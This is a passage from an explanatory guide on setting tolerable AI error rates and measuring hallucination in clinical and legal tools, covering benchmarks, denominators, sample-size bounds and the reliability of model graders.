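"Expected" means the average over many months. Suppose the hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month, 12% contain an invented detail, 5% of those details are serious, and reviewers miss 40% of the serious ones. In an average month, 1,200 summaries would then contain an invented detail, 60 of those details would be serious, and reviewers would miss 24 of the 60. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) also reports a 12% rate, but for single claims rather than whole summaries.

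If the hospital will accept only two a month, it can run the formula backwards. Two divided by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 is 0.01, so at most 1% of summaries may contain an invented detail. The model would have to improve twelvefold, or the hospital would have to change one of the other numbers:

| Assumption changed | Serious errors getting through each month | Error rate that meets a limit of two |
|---|---|---|
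| None | 24 | 1% |
| 1% of errors are serious | 4.8 | 5% |
| 10% of errors are serious | 48 | 0.5% |
| 44% of errors are serious | 211 | 0.11% |
| Reviewers miss 10% | 6 | 4% |
| Reviewers miss 80% | 48 | 0.5% |

The severity of errors and the share that reviewers catch matter exactly as much as the model's error rate, and a hospital often knows less about them. The 40% figure is hypothetical, and evidence on how many errors reviewers catch falls under the design of human review.

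The multiplication also works only if the last number applies to serious errors in this system's summaries. A catch rate for all errors may be too high, because typing mistakes are easy to see. If reviewers miss 70% of the serious errors, 42 get through instead of 24. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that reviewers could miss serious errors because a model trained on human medical writing may reproduce the patterns of reasoning that mislead clinicians, so that both go wrong on the same cases. Omissions need a separate calculation, with their own severity and catch rate.

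"Two a month" is also ambiguous, because it could mean an average or a limit. If errors occur independently, a system that averages two errors a month will exceed two in about a third of months. A hospital that wants to stay within that limit in 19 months out of 20 needs an average of about 0.8 errors a month, which lowers the permitted error rate from 1% to 0.4%.

### Why "99% accurate" means little

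Suppose a vendor promises 99% accuracy. If this refers to claims, and errors are independent, about 26% of thirty-claim summaries will contain at least one error, compared with 1% if it refers to whole summaries. In the example above, an error rate of 1% of summaries just meets the limit. Twenty serious errors would get through each month at ten times the volume, and five would at the original volume without reviewers.

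The percentage also doesn't show which errors remain. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), models answered multiple-choice radiology questions. When they received clean evidence written by clinicians, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% of answers, but nearly half of the remaining errors were high-risk. A system with 73.5% accuracy would make fewer high-risk errors than these models did at 94.1% if only 5% of its errors were high-risk.

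### Choosing a comparator

In its framework, NIST calls for human baselines when an AI system will support or replace human work, and acknowledges that they are hard to standardise. These baselines are rarely close to perfect. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley et al., 2018) examined 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional corrected it and the physician signed it. Of the signed notes, 42% still contained an error, and 7.8% contained one that could plausibly affect the patient's care, a bill or a lawsuit. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers compared each note with its recording and so would not have counted mistakes that the physician dictated.

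By comparison, a limit of two serious errors a month looks extremely strict, although "serious" would normally mean something worse than Zhou and colleagues' threshold requires. The hospital may still have good reasons for the limit, but it should know that it is holding the model to a much stricter standard than it has applied to its staff.

A comparison between a model and physicians can depend on which errors a hospital counts. In the discharge summary study, reviewers assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or the model had written each one. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82, so a hospital that counts every error would prefer the physicians. But the model and the physicians made about the same number of errors that could cause permanent harm (six and five, respectively).

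Comparisons of people and models should also use the same cases and graders. Asgari and colleagues' best prompts produced fewer errors and omissions than an earlier published figure of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But when clinicians wrote notes from the team's own transcripts, they produced slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions. Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and the human notes scored higher every time, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Working conditions also matter, because those note-takers only had to write the notes, and a clinician who is also examining the patient might do worse.

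Legal research also has a human baseline. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions, and counted an answer as accurate only if it was substantively correct with no incorrect elements. The lawyers scored 71% and Alexi, one of the products, scored 80%, according to an Alexi press release on Business Wire. A firm that insists on 99% accuracy would therefore reject its own lawyers' research. But it might reasonably set a separate, much lower error limit for invented cases, since a judge may punish an invented case more harshly than an incomplete analysis.

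An existing tool is the right comparator when staff already use one. "No service" is the most lenient comparator, and it is easy to abuse. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst model, so even that model looks better. This difference would matter to a patient who had no other source of advice. But a vendor that compares its product with no service is using the wrong comparator for most clinics, where the alternative is a generalist with reference books, perhaps waiting for a specialist.

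### Who should set the tolerance

NIST leaves organisations, industries, communities and policymakers to set the tolerance, and advises drawing on a broad set of interested parties when deciding whether to deploy. In a hospital, clinicians can best grade the errors, patients can best say which harms they mind most, and the managers who will answer for the result should sign the document. The vendor should supply evidence but have no vote, because it earns money if the system passes.

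Asking people what error rate they would accept is of limited use in setting one. When Lenskjold and colleagues surveyed the Copenhagen radiology department, staff accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. By that standard, they would reject an AI system with a 9% error rate in favour of colleagues who make more mistakes. Most of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* expected medical technology to make no errors at all. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, which surveyed 3,086 people in Germany, reports that the public's estimates of the error rate are too low and that the rate they would accept is lower still.

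Some of this strictness is reasonable because, as two of the women pointed out, an AI system can repeat the same mistake across many patients. That justifies a lower limit for errors likely to recur in the same form, but not a demand for perfection, which would leave patients with the current, higher human error rate. Anyone consulted should be told the human error rate before proposing a limit.

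### Rare catastrophic errors

The strictness about repeated faults points to a weakness in the formula. Two systems could each let through an average of two serious errors a month. One does so at a fairly steady rate. The other lets none through for four years, until an update makes it drop the word "not" from allergy records and puts 98 patients at risk in a single month. Despite having the same average, the second system could kill several people before anyone noticed.

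Hospitals should also set a separate limit for each grade of harm. If they instead gave each grade points and limited only the total, a system could offset a fatal error by avoiding enough small ones. They should treat a fault that affects many patients as a grade of its own, much as Asgari and colleagues' scale places several deaths above one.

For the worst grade of error, even a separate error rate may not work. Suppose the hospital will accept one potentially fatal error in ten years. At 10,000 summaries a month, that is one in 1.2 million, far too rare for a test on a few hundred summaries to confirm. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that expert review of samples cannot reliably find rare but severe failures. The requirement for such errors should instead be a limit on what the model may do. The hospital could, for example, have ordinary software copy allergies and doses straight from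 the record, and forbid the model to write them.

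## Measuring how often a system is wrong

Once a hospital has decided what error rate it will tolerate, it needs a measured rate to compare with that limit. Testers can measure one in four main ways. They can ask short questions with known answers, split long answers into claims and search for evidence on each, compare answers with documents the model received, or rerun conversations in which users reported a mistake. All four produce a percentage called an error rate or a hallucination rate, but these percentages often can't be compared with each other because testers count different things as errors and divide by different totals.

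### Short questions with known answers

The simplest method is to ask a model for a single fact, such as the year a scientist won a prize, and compare the reply with a stored answer. In OpenAI's SimpleQA, a grader model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that leaves out duplicates and questions whose stored answers were doubtful.

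The main metric of SimpleQA Verified is an F-score, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and b is the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. On the original SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had nearly the same accuracy, but their F-scores would be about 30% and 24% because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions and o4-mini almost never abstained. When Google's researchers released SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6%.

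*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, uses harder questions. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention earns nothing, so the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. In November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored slightly above zero.

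A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and 79% of questions correct. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than these numbers show. It publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, scores on those should be noticeably higher, but across 86 models they were on average 0.2 points lower.

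The test measures what a model remembers, and a product that can search the web might do much better on the same questions. The questions are also difficult by design, so we shouldn't expect Fable 5.2 to be wrong as often in ordinary use. Results differ by subject. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and xAI's Grok 4 led in health, so a hospital should look at the health scores before the overall ranking.

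### Three denominators

Fable 5.2 has an index of 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it answered 12% wrongly and abstained or gave only part of the answer on the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly. For Fable 5.2 that is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the exact value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

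Fable 5.2, the top-ranked model, has a hallucination rate of 57%, meaning that when it doesn't know an answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time instead of holding back. The chance that a given answer is wrong is lower, at 13% (12 out of 91).

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its index would be among the top three, which all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, also has a low rate, 8%. A model that small stores few obscure facts, so it probably abstains on most questions. The table shows what these rates would mean if Carbon answered 65% of the questions correctly and LFM3-1.7B answered 10% correctly, with partial answers treated as abstentions.

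| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are wrong | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (if 65% correct) | 65% | 1.4% | 33.6% | 2% | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B (if 10% correct) | 10% | 7.2% | 82.8% | 42% | 8% |

On these assumptions, the small model's hallucination rate is a seventh of Fable 5.2's, but its answers are wrong three times as often. Carbon looks good on both measures but answers fewer questions. A nurse who can phone a pharmacist would probably prefer Carbon, since the nurse only has to make a call when it abstains. Someone with nobody to phone might prefer Fable 5.2.

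A hospital that wants to calculate expected harm from the number of answers its staff will use needs the error rate among answers given. If it used 57% instead of 13%, it would overestimate the harm more than fourfold.

### Long answers split into claims

Professionals rarely ask a model for just a single date. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to test longer texts. They asked models to write short biographies, then split each biography into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT scored 58%. The score alone favours models that write very little, because a model can get 100% with one safe sentence.

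Google DeepMind's SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web search. A model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, sends queries to a search engine and decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE's metric also rewards an answer for containing enough facts. It is called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts that the tester considers sufficient:

**F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)**

P is the share of the answer's claims that are supported. R is the number of supported claims divided by K, and can't exceed 1. Suppose K is 8. An answer with four claims, all of them true, has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. An answer with ten claims, two of them false, has P = 0.8 and R = 1, so it scores 0.89. The second answer scores higher despite its two false claims, but a nurse reading about a drug might well prefer the first.

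Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026), in *AdversaRiskQA*, used this metric to test an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, on basic legal questions with and without a false statement in the question. The score rose from 68.7 to 82.7 when they added the falsehood, which is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of the law. They suggest that the score rose because the model wrote longer answers, with an average of 8.1 facts instead of 6.4.

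Testers can also correct scores for length directly. On HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Biographies are also an unrepresentative sample of what people ask. For FactBench, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues instead took prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Their checker, VERIFY, splits an answer into units, searches the web for evidence on those that can be checked, and labels each of these supported, unsupported or undecidable. The error rate therefore also depends on whether the denominator includes undecidable claims. If 85 claims out of 100 are supported, five are unsupported and ten are undecidable, the error rate is 5% of all claims or 5.6% of the claims that the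 checker could settle. It would be 15% if every undecidable claim were false.

OpenAI runs a similar test on prompts that represent real ChatGPT use. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model with web access looks for factual errors in the responses, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, which did not include medicine: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news.

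A model's measured error rate can depend heavily on whether it can browse the web. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five models, none of which was wrong on more than 5.7% of claims in any of three public tests, including FActScore. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models, the worst of which was wrong on 37.7% of its claims in FActScore. The rates with browsing do not apply to a hospital whose security rules keep the model off the web.

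### Answers checked against supplied documents

The evidence for checking a summary of one patient's record is in the record, so searching the web won't help. Tests that check a response against a supplied document measure groundedness. The best-known general one is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024. It has 1,719 tasks, each with a document of up to about 20,000 words and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. Several grading models first reject responses that don't address the request, so a model can't raise its score by being evasive. They then fail any response with even one claim that the document doesn't support, so the score is the share of fully grounded responses. The best model at launch scored 83.6%.

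Asgari and colleagues applied the same idea to medical notes, with human graders. A model wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors, from a group of 50, compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if they found no support. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

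The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. Of these, 43% were inventions and 30% were false negations. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what should happen next. Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations, with 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. The omission rate of 3.45% is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because it is a share of sentences in the transcripts, which were almost four times as long as the notes.

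The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments that gave the model different instructions, and no clinic would use all 18. When the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, there were 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with four under an earlier prompt. Another change reduced the number from four to one, which the paper reports as a 75% reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. A buyer should therefore test a product with the exact instructions it will use.

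In August 2026, researchers from Mount Sinai in New York posted a preprint on a much larger evaluation, which used real records. It tested a summarising tool built into Epic, a widely used health records system. According to Yesil Science, the researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a system of seven hospitals. They used 30 of the summaries to develop an automated detector that splits summaries into short claims and looks for hallucinations. On five others, its verdicts matched those of physicians for 97% of 295 claims. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

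Five summaries are a small sample for validating a detector, and its mistakes could make the measured rate too high or too low. A mismatch with the record shows only that a claim is ungrounded, although Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated.

Two other findings would worry a hospital at least as much. The tool used on average only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, so it could have missed a lot. It was also inconsistent, as only 37.9% of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries had the same meaning. A tester who checks one summary per patient can still estimate the average error rate, but a doctor who reopens a chart an hour later may read a different summary.

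The Epic tool's rate of 11.79% and the 1.47% in Asgari and colleagues' study were measured too differently to show that the tool is eight times worse than the model in that study. The Epic study used a detector to flag short claims, while Asgari and colleagues had doctors check sentences. The Epic tool also had a harder task, because it summarised years of scattered notes rather than a single conversation. If anything, the rates understate the difference a reader would notice, since the Epic summaries contained about seven flagged claims each and the consultation notes contained fewer than one hallucinated sentence for every two notes.

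Errors can also depend on local conditions that no public test covers, and a hospital can find these only by testing the system on its own notes. In the review of Penda Health's tool in Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues sorted the 50 responses with hallucinations by type. Fourteen involved misread drug names or abbreviations. In one, the model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another case, the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

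### From single claims to whole documents

The formula behind the earlier example of 99% accuracy applies to sentences as well as claims. If each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, and errors are independent, the probability that a document of n sentences contains at least one is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

At Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰), assuming errors occur independently.

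Errors are probably not independent, because a muddled conversation or a bad prompt can produce several in one note. The 191 hallucinated sentences affected at most 42% of the 450 notes, and only 14% if they came three to a note. A tester who has marked every sentence can count the affected notes, and buyers should ask for that count.

The formula can also be used to calculate the highest acceptable error rate per sentence. The hospital in the earlier example could accept an invented detail in at most 1% of its summaries. For summaries of 30 sentences, that requires an error rate of about 0.03% per sentence, or one sentence in 3,000. Asgari and colleagues' average was 44 times as high. At the Mount Sinai detector's rate, almost every summary of about 60 claims would contain at least one flagged claim.

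OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 show the same effect in ordinary chatbot use. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A vendor could truthfully quote either number, but a lawyer who reads whole responses needs the second, which is about seven times as high.

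Readers can't convert a per-claim error rate into the share of responses with a major error unless they know how long the responses are and what counts as major. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 4.5% per claim and an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If its errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one, but only 4.8% contained a major one. Most of its errors may have been minor, they may have been concentrated in a few responses, or both.

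Aigazine reports that in the later test, in December, GPT-5 Thinking was wrong on 1.1% of claims and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. Its rate per claim had fallen to a quarter of the August figure, while its rate per response had risen by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model itself between the two tests. Because the same model's results differ this much, comparing one model's August figure with another's December figure would not show which model is more accurate.

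Figures published on the same day can give different impressions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. This is a relative reduction, measured with search and at the highest reasoning effort. In absolute terms, the share of responses with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1% with search, and from 12.7% to 12.0% without it. The system card for the same model describes it as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, which is compatible with the 30% figure.

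### Conversations that users flagged

The fourth kind of test starts from known failures. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI collected de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It had Astra respond to the same conversations, then measured how often the response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and the gap was widest at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

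OpenAI warns that it expects these error rates to be much higher than those in production, because the test uses conversations chosen for being prone to hallucination. A buyer who treats them as Astra's ordinary error rate will overestimate how often it is wrong. The test is more useful for checking whether known faults persist in a new model. A hospital could build its own version from its doctors' and patients' complaints.

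This method has two weaknesses, and OpenAI's warning covers neither. First, users report only the errors they notice, so errors that look normal, such as naming one blood pressure drug in place of another, will mostly be missing from the set.

Second, the selection can favour the new model. Suppose two models each make errors in 5% of conversations, at random. A tester collects 1,000 conversations in which the old model was wrong and gives them to the new one, which makes errors in about 50. The new model seems to have removed 95% of the errors, although it is no better than the old one. A fair comparison requires running the old model again on the same conversations, which removes much of this bias. Some will remain if the old model's errors tend to recur on the same questions. OpenAI doesn't say which earlier models the flagged conversations came from, so it is hard to tell how much of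 Astra's advantage over Sol this bias could explain.

Improvement figures also vary with the choice of test. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of evidence on published claims, records two of OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both figures are relative reductions, so they don't show how often the model is wrong. A 52.5% reduction could take a model's error rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to about 0.5%, and a hospital that tolerates at most 1% would accept only the second.

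Published scores can also depend on the vendor's settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer on Astra's launch post that scores are the maximum across effort levels, or amounts of reasoning. A customer who runs the model at a cheaper setting may get worse results.

### Correct answers that still fail

All four methods check whether statements are true or supported, but a response can pass that check and still mislead the person who asked. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, using questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia. They wrote 2,000 questions, used 1,700 to develop their system and kept 300 for the final test. Two legal experts judged every response to the 300 test questions.

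The experts separately assessed whether each response applied the right law to the right kind of tenancy and whether its sources existed, were relevant and supported its claims. A third assessment covered whether the system was right to answer, ask for a missing fact, decline or refer the renter to someone else. The experts also kept a list of hard failures, such as an invented citation, an unsupported deadline or a dangerous omission. A response counted as trustworthy only if it met every applicable requirement and had no hard failure.

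The researchers compared five versions of the system, all built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each version added a safeguard to the one before. Four are shown here.

| Version | Correct answer | Trustworthy response | Hard failure | Right decision to answer, ask, decline or refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 68.3% |
| Evidence selected first | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 69.0% |
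| Claims also checked against evidence | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 69.0% |
| All safeguards | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 88.7% |

The accuracy of the first and last versions differs by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance, but the last version had about a quarter as many hard failures. The two middle versions have identical accuracy, but one gave a trustworthy response to 18 more of the 300 questions. With direct generation, at least 71 responses had the correct answer but failed the full test.

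The last column shows how separate these failures are. Selecting and checking evidence barely changed how often the system correctly decided whether to answer. That rate improved only when the researchers added a step for making the decision. Suppose a renter asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit but doesn't say why the landlord wants it. A system that answers without finding out the reason could give a correct, well-sourced rule and still do harm, because the rule might not fit the renter's case.

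Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current products. The questions were also neater than most renters' accounts of their problems. The gap between accuracy and trustworthiness still gives a law firm or tenants' advice service reason to score all three parts, because a better model could easily narrow it in one part but not another.

### Questions with false premises

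Real questions often contain mistakes, unlike most test questions. A tired doctor may ask how to adjust a drug for a kidney problem that the patient doesn't have. Szelestey and colleagues tested how models respond to false premises, using 200 questions about health, 100 about finance and 100 about law. Each begins with a confident falsehood, such as "As we know, the first successful human organ transplant was a heart" (it was a kidney), and then asks a related question. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether a reader of the response would realise that the premise was false. Its verdicts matched people's on 90% to 95% of a sample.

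GPT-5 did best, averaging 90.2%, and the five open-weight models scored between 69.3% and 78.2%. All six models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Larger models did not always score higher, since Qwen3-30B beat Qwen3-Next-80B. The models did better on advanced legal questions than on basic ones, and the researchers suggest that popular myths about the law may have contaminated the training data. Only one of the six models corrected the claim that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason.

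The ranking changes if empty or garbled responses don't count as wrong. The researchers removed every question on which any model failed to give a usable response, then rescored all six models on the rest. Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 73.3% to 94.7% and overtook GPT-5, which scored 91.4%. The new percentages are consistent only with a set of 225 questions, so this step discarded 175 of the original 400. Many of those concerned police powers, pregnancy or mental health, where safety filters may have blocked the response. The second score measures how well Qwen3-Next-80B corrects falsehoods when it gives a usable response. For a clinic, the first score is closer to what staff would experience, although a blank response is much less dangerous than one that accepts the falsehood.

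Some of the failures are also debatable. One question states that the cash-to-revenue ratio is a common measure of solvency, which is false, and then asks what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. All six models failed it. A model could explain the debt-to-equity ratio perfectly and still fail for ignoring a false remark that didn't affect the answer. In the doctor's question about a kidney problem, however, ignoring the false premise could lead to the wrong dose. A hospital that writes its own questions of this kind should therefore use false premises that would change the answer, drawn from mistakes its staff have made.

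## Judging whether a test result supports deployment

A measured error rate below the tolerance is not enough on its own to justify deploying a system. The test may have used too few cases, the grader may have made mistakes, the cases or settings may have differed from real use, or the report may leave out the details a reader needs to check for these problems.

### Too few cases

Suppose a hospital will accept an invented detail in at most 1% of its summaries, and physicians find none in 100 test summaries. This result does not show that the system meets the limit, because a system with a true error rate of 2% would produce 100 clean summaries about 13% of the time.

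If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% and call it the 95% upper bound. A system with a higher error rate could still produce no errors, but the chance would be below 5%. The bound is very close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. A hundred error-free summaries therefore give an upper bound of about 3%. The hospital would need about 300 to lower the bound to 1%, and about 750 to meet the stricter limit of 0.4%.

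Penda Health's early audit in Nairobi found no unsafe output in 99 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of unsafe output. A later review found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The bound accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for differences in reviewers' standards or changes to the tool.

A system can also pass with some errors if the test is large enough:

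| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 4 | 913 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Four errors in 1,000 summaries give an upper bound of about 0.92%, which passes, but five give about 1.05%, which fails even though the measured rate is only 0.5%. These are one-sided 95% bounds, which have a 5% chance of falling below the true rate. Many reports instead give a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Its upper end for four errors is about 1.02%, which would fail. The hospital should decide which method to use before the test, along with its other counting rules.

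A larger test is also less likely to fail a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of producing 300 summaries without an error, but a 95% chance of making four or fewer errors in 1,000. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass the 300-summary test about 5% of the time and the 1,000-summary test about 3% of the time.

Those chances apply to a single attempt. A vendor whose system is wrong 1% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing the 300-summary test at least once in five tries, so the hospital needs to know about every attempt. It should also set the number of cases in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as the count looks good will pass too many bad systems.

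The test cases must also be independent and counted in the same unit as the tolerance. If the tolerance applies to summaries, 300 error-free claims from ten summaries count as ten cases. Thirty summaries of one patient's record provide much less evidence than thirty independent cases, because a confusing record could cause errors in all of them or none.

To confirm that the system makes no more than one potentially fatal error in 1.2 million summaries, the hospital would need to check 3.6 million summaries and find no such error. It would take the hospital thirty years to produce that many.

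### Graders that make mistakes

Few hospitals can have physicians read 1,000 summaries every time a vendor updates its model, so testers often use another model as the grader. They measure the grader's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and its specificity, the share of correct answers it marks as correct. To estimate both, people label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the grader's.

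Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these numbers to correct a grader's results, with a formula that statisticians developed in 1978 for screening tests. For an error rate, it is:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity marks 3% of 10,000 answers as wrong, the true error rate is 0.01 divided by 0.78, or about 1.3%. About 128 answers are wrong, of which the grader catches 103 and misses 25. It also flags about 197 correct answers, because there are far more correct answers than wrong ones.

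For the same reason, an imperfect grader tends to overstate the error rate of a good system and understate that of a bad one. With this grader, the change from overstating to understating happens at a true error rate of about 9%.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The humans found 28% of the answers wrong, while the model marked 37.9% wrong, partly because it rejected correct answers that were short on detail. The model caught 97% of the wrong answers but accepted only 85% of the correct ones. If these rates held for a system that was wrong 1% of the time, the model would mark about 16% of that system's answers wrong.

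Correcting the rate may not settle whether a system passes. In the example with a 3% observed rate, a grader specificity of 97.5% instead of 98% would halve the corrected rate to about 0.6%. If the grader's specificity were estimated from 1,000 correct answers and its sensitivity from 100 wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval from zero to about 2.4%, which is too wide to show whether the system meets a 1% limit.

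It would take less work for people to read the 300 flagged answers. They would confirm about 103 errors, or 1.03% of the 10,000 answers, and the system would fail however many errors the grader had missed. If they confirmed only 20, they would also have to read a random sample of the answers the grader accepted, to estimate how many errors it had missed.

### Using one grader on different systems

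Testers often estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity once, then reuse those estimates to correct results for other systems. Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when the new system has a different error rate, provided that the grader's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. In practice, the verdicts often depend on other things too.

Correcting a grader model's scores can make a wrong result worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both scores with labels from only one of the models, Gemma came out 33 points lower, with an interval that clearly excluded zero.

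The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a number that close to zero greatly magnifies any error. Labelling answers from each model separately and using a different correction put Gemma ahead by about 15 points instead of five. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a grader is this poor, instead of looking for the most favourable method.

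Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found similar problems in groundedness tests. They ran five automatic graders on 11 collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Two of the graders, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller specialised model, had nearly the same average accuracy (76% and 77%) but often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the data into 14 sets, and in five of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two graders were flagged by both.

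Equally accurate graders can give very different error rates for the same summaries. In one test, GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the share of unsupported claims was 12 points too low, and another grader's was 11 points too high. When a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, their estimates of the failure rate were off by 18 and 21 points. A vendor could therefore choose the grader that reports fewer errors and truthfully say that it is as accurate as the other.

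Godbole and Jia also tried the correction formula on four datasets, using labelled answers from one system to correct the results of five others. It made the estimates worse on three of the four. The results were worst when the labelled answers came from the system with the fewest errors. On one dataset, the average mistake in the estimated error rate rose from 4.5 points to 65.6, because there were so few wrong answers for measuring how well the grader caught them. Adjusting the confidence threshold at which the grader flagged a claim worked better, reducing the average mistake on all four datasets.

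These graders date from 2024, and newer ones are probably more accurate. But the 2024 graders struggled with unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording, and in summaries they caught only about half of them. This should worry a hospital, where a summary could repeat a line from a patient's record but drop the word "not".

### Choosing and checking a grader

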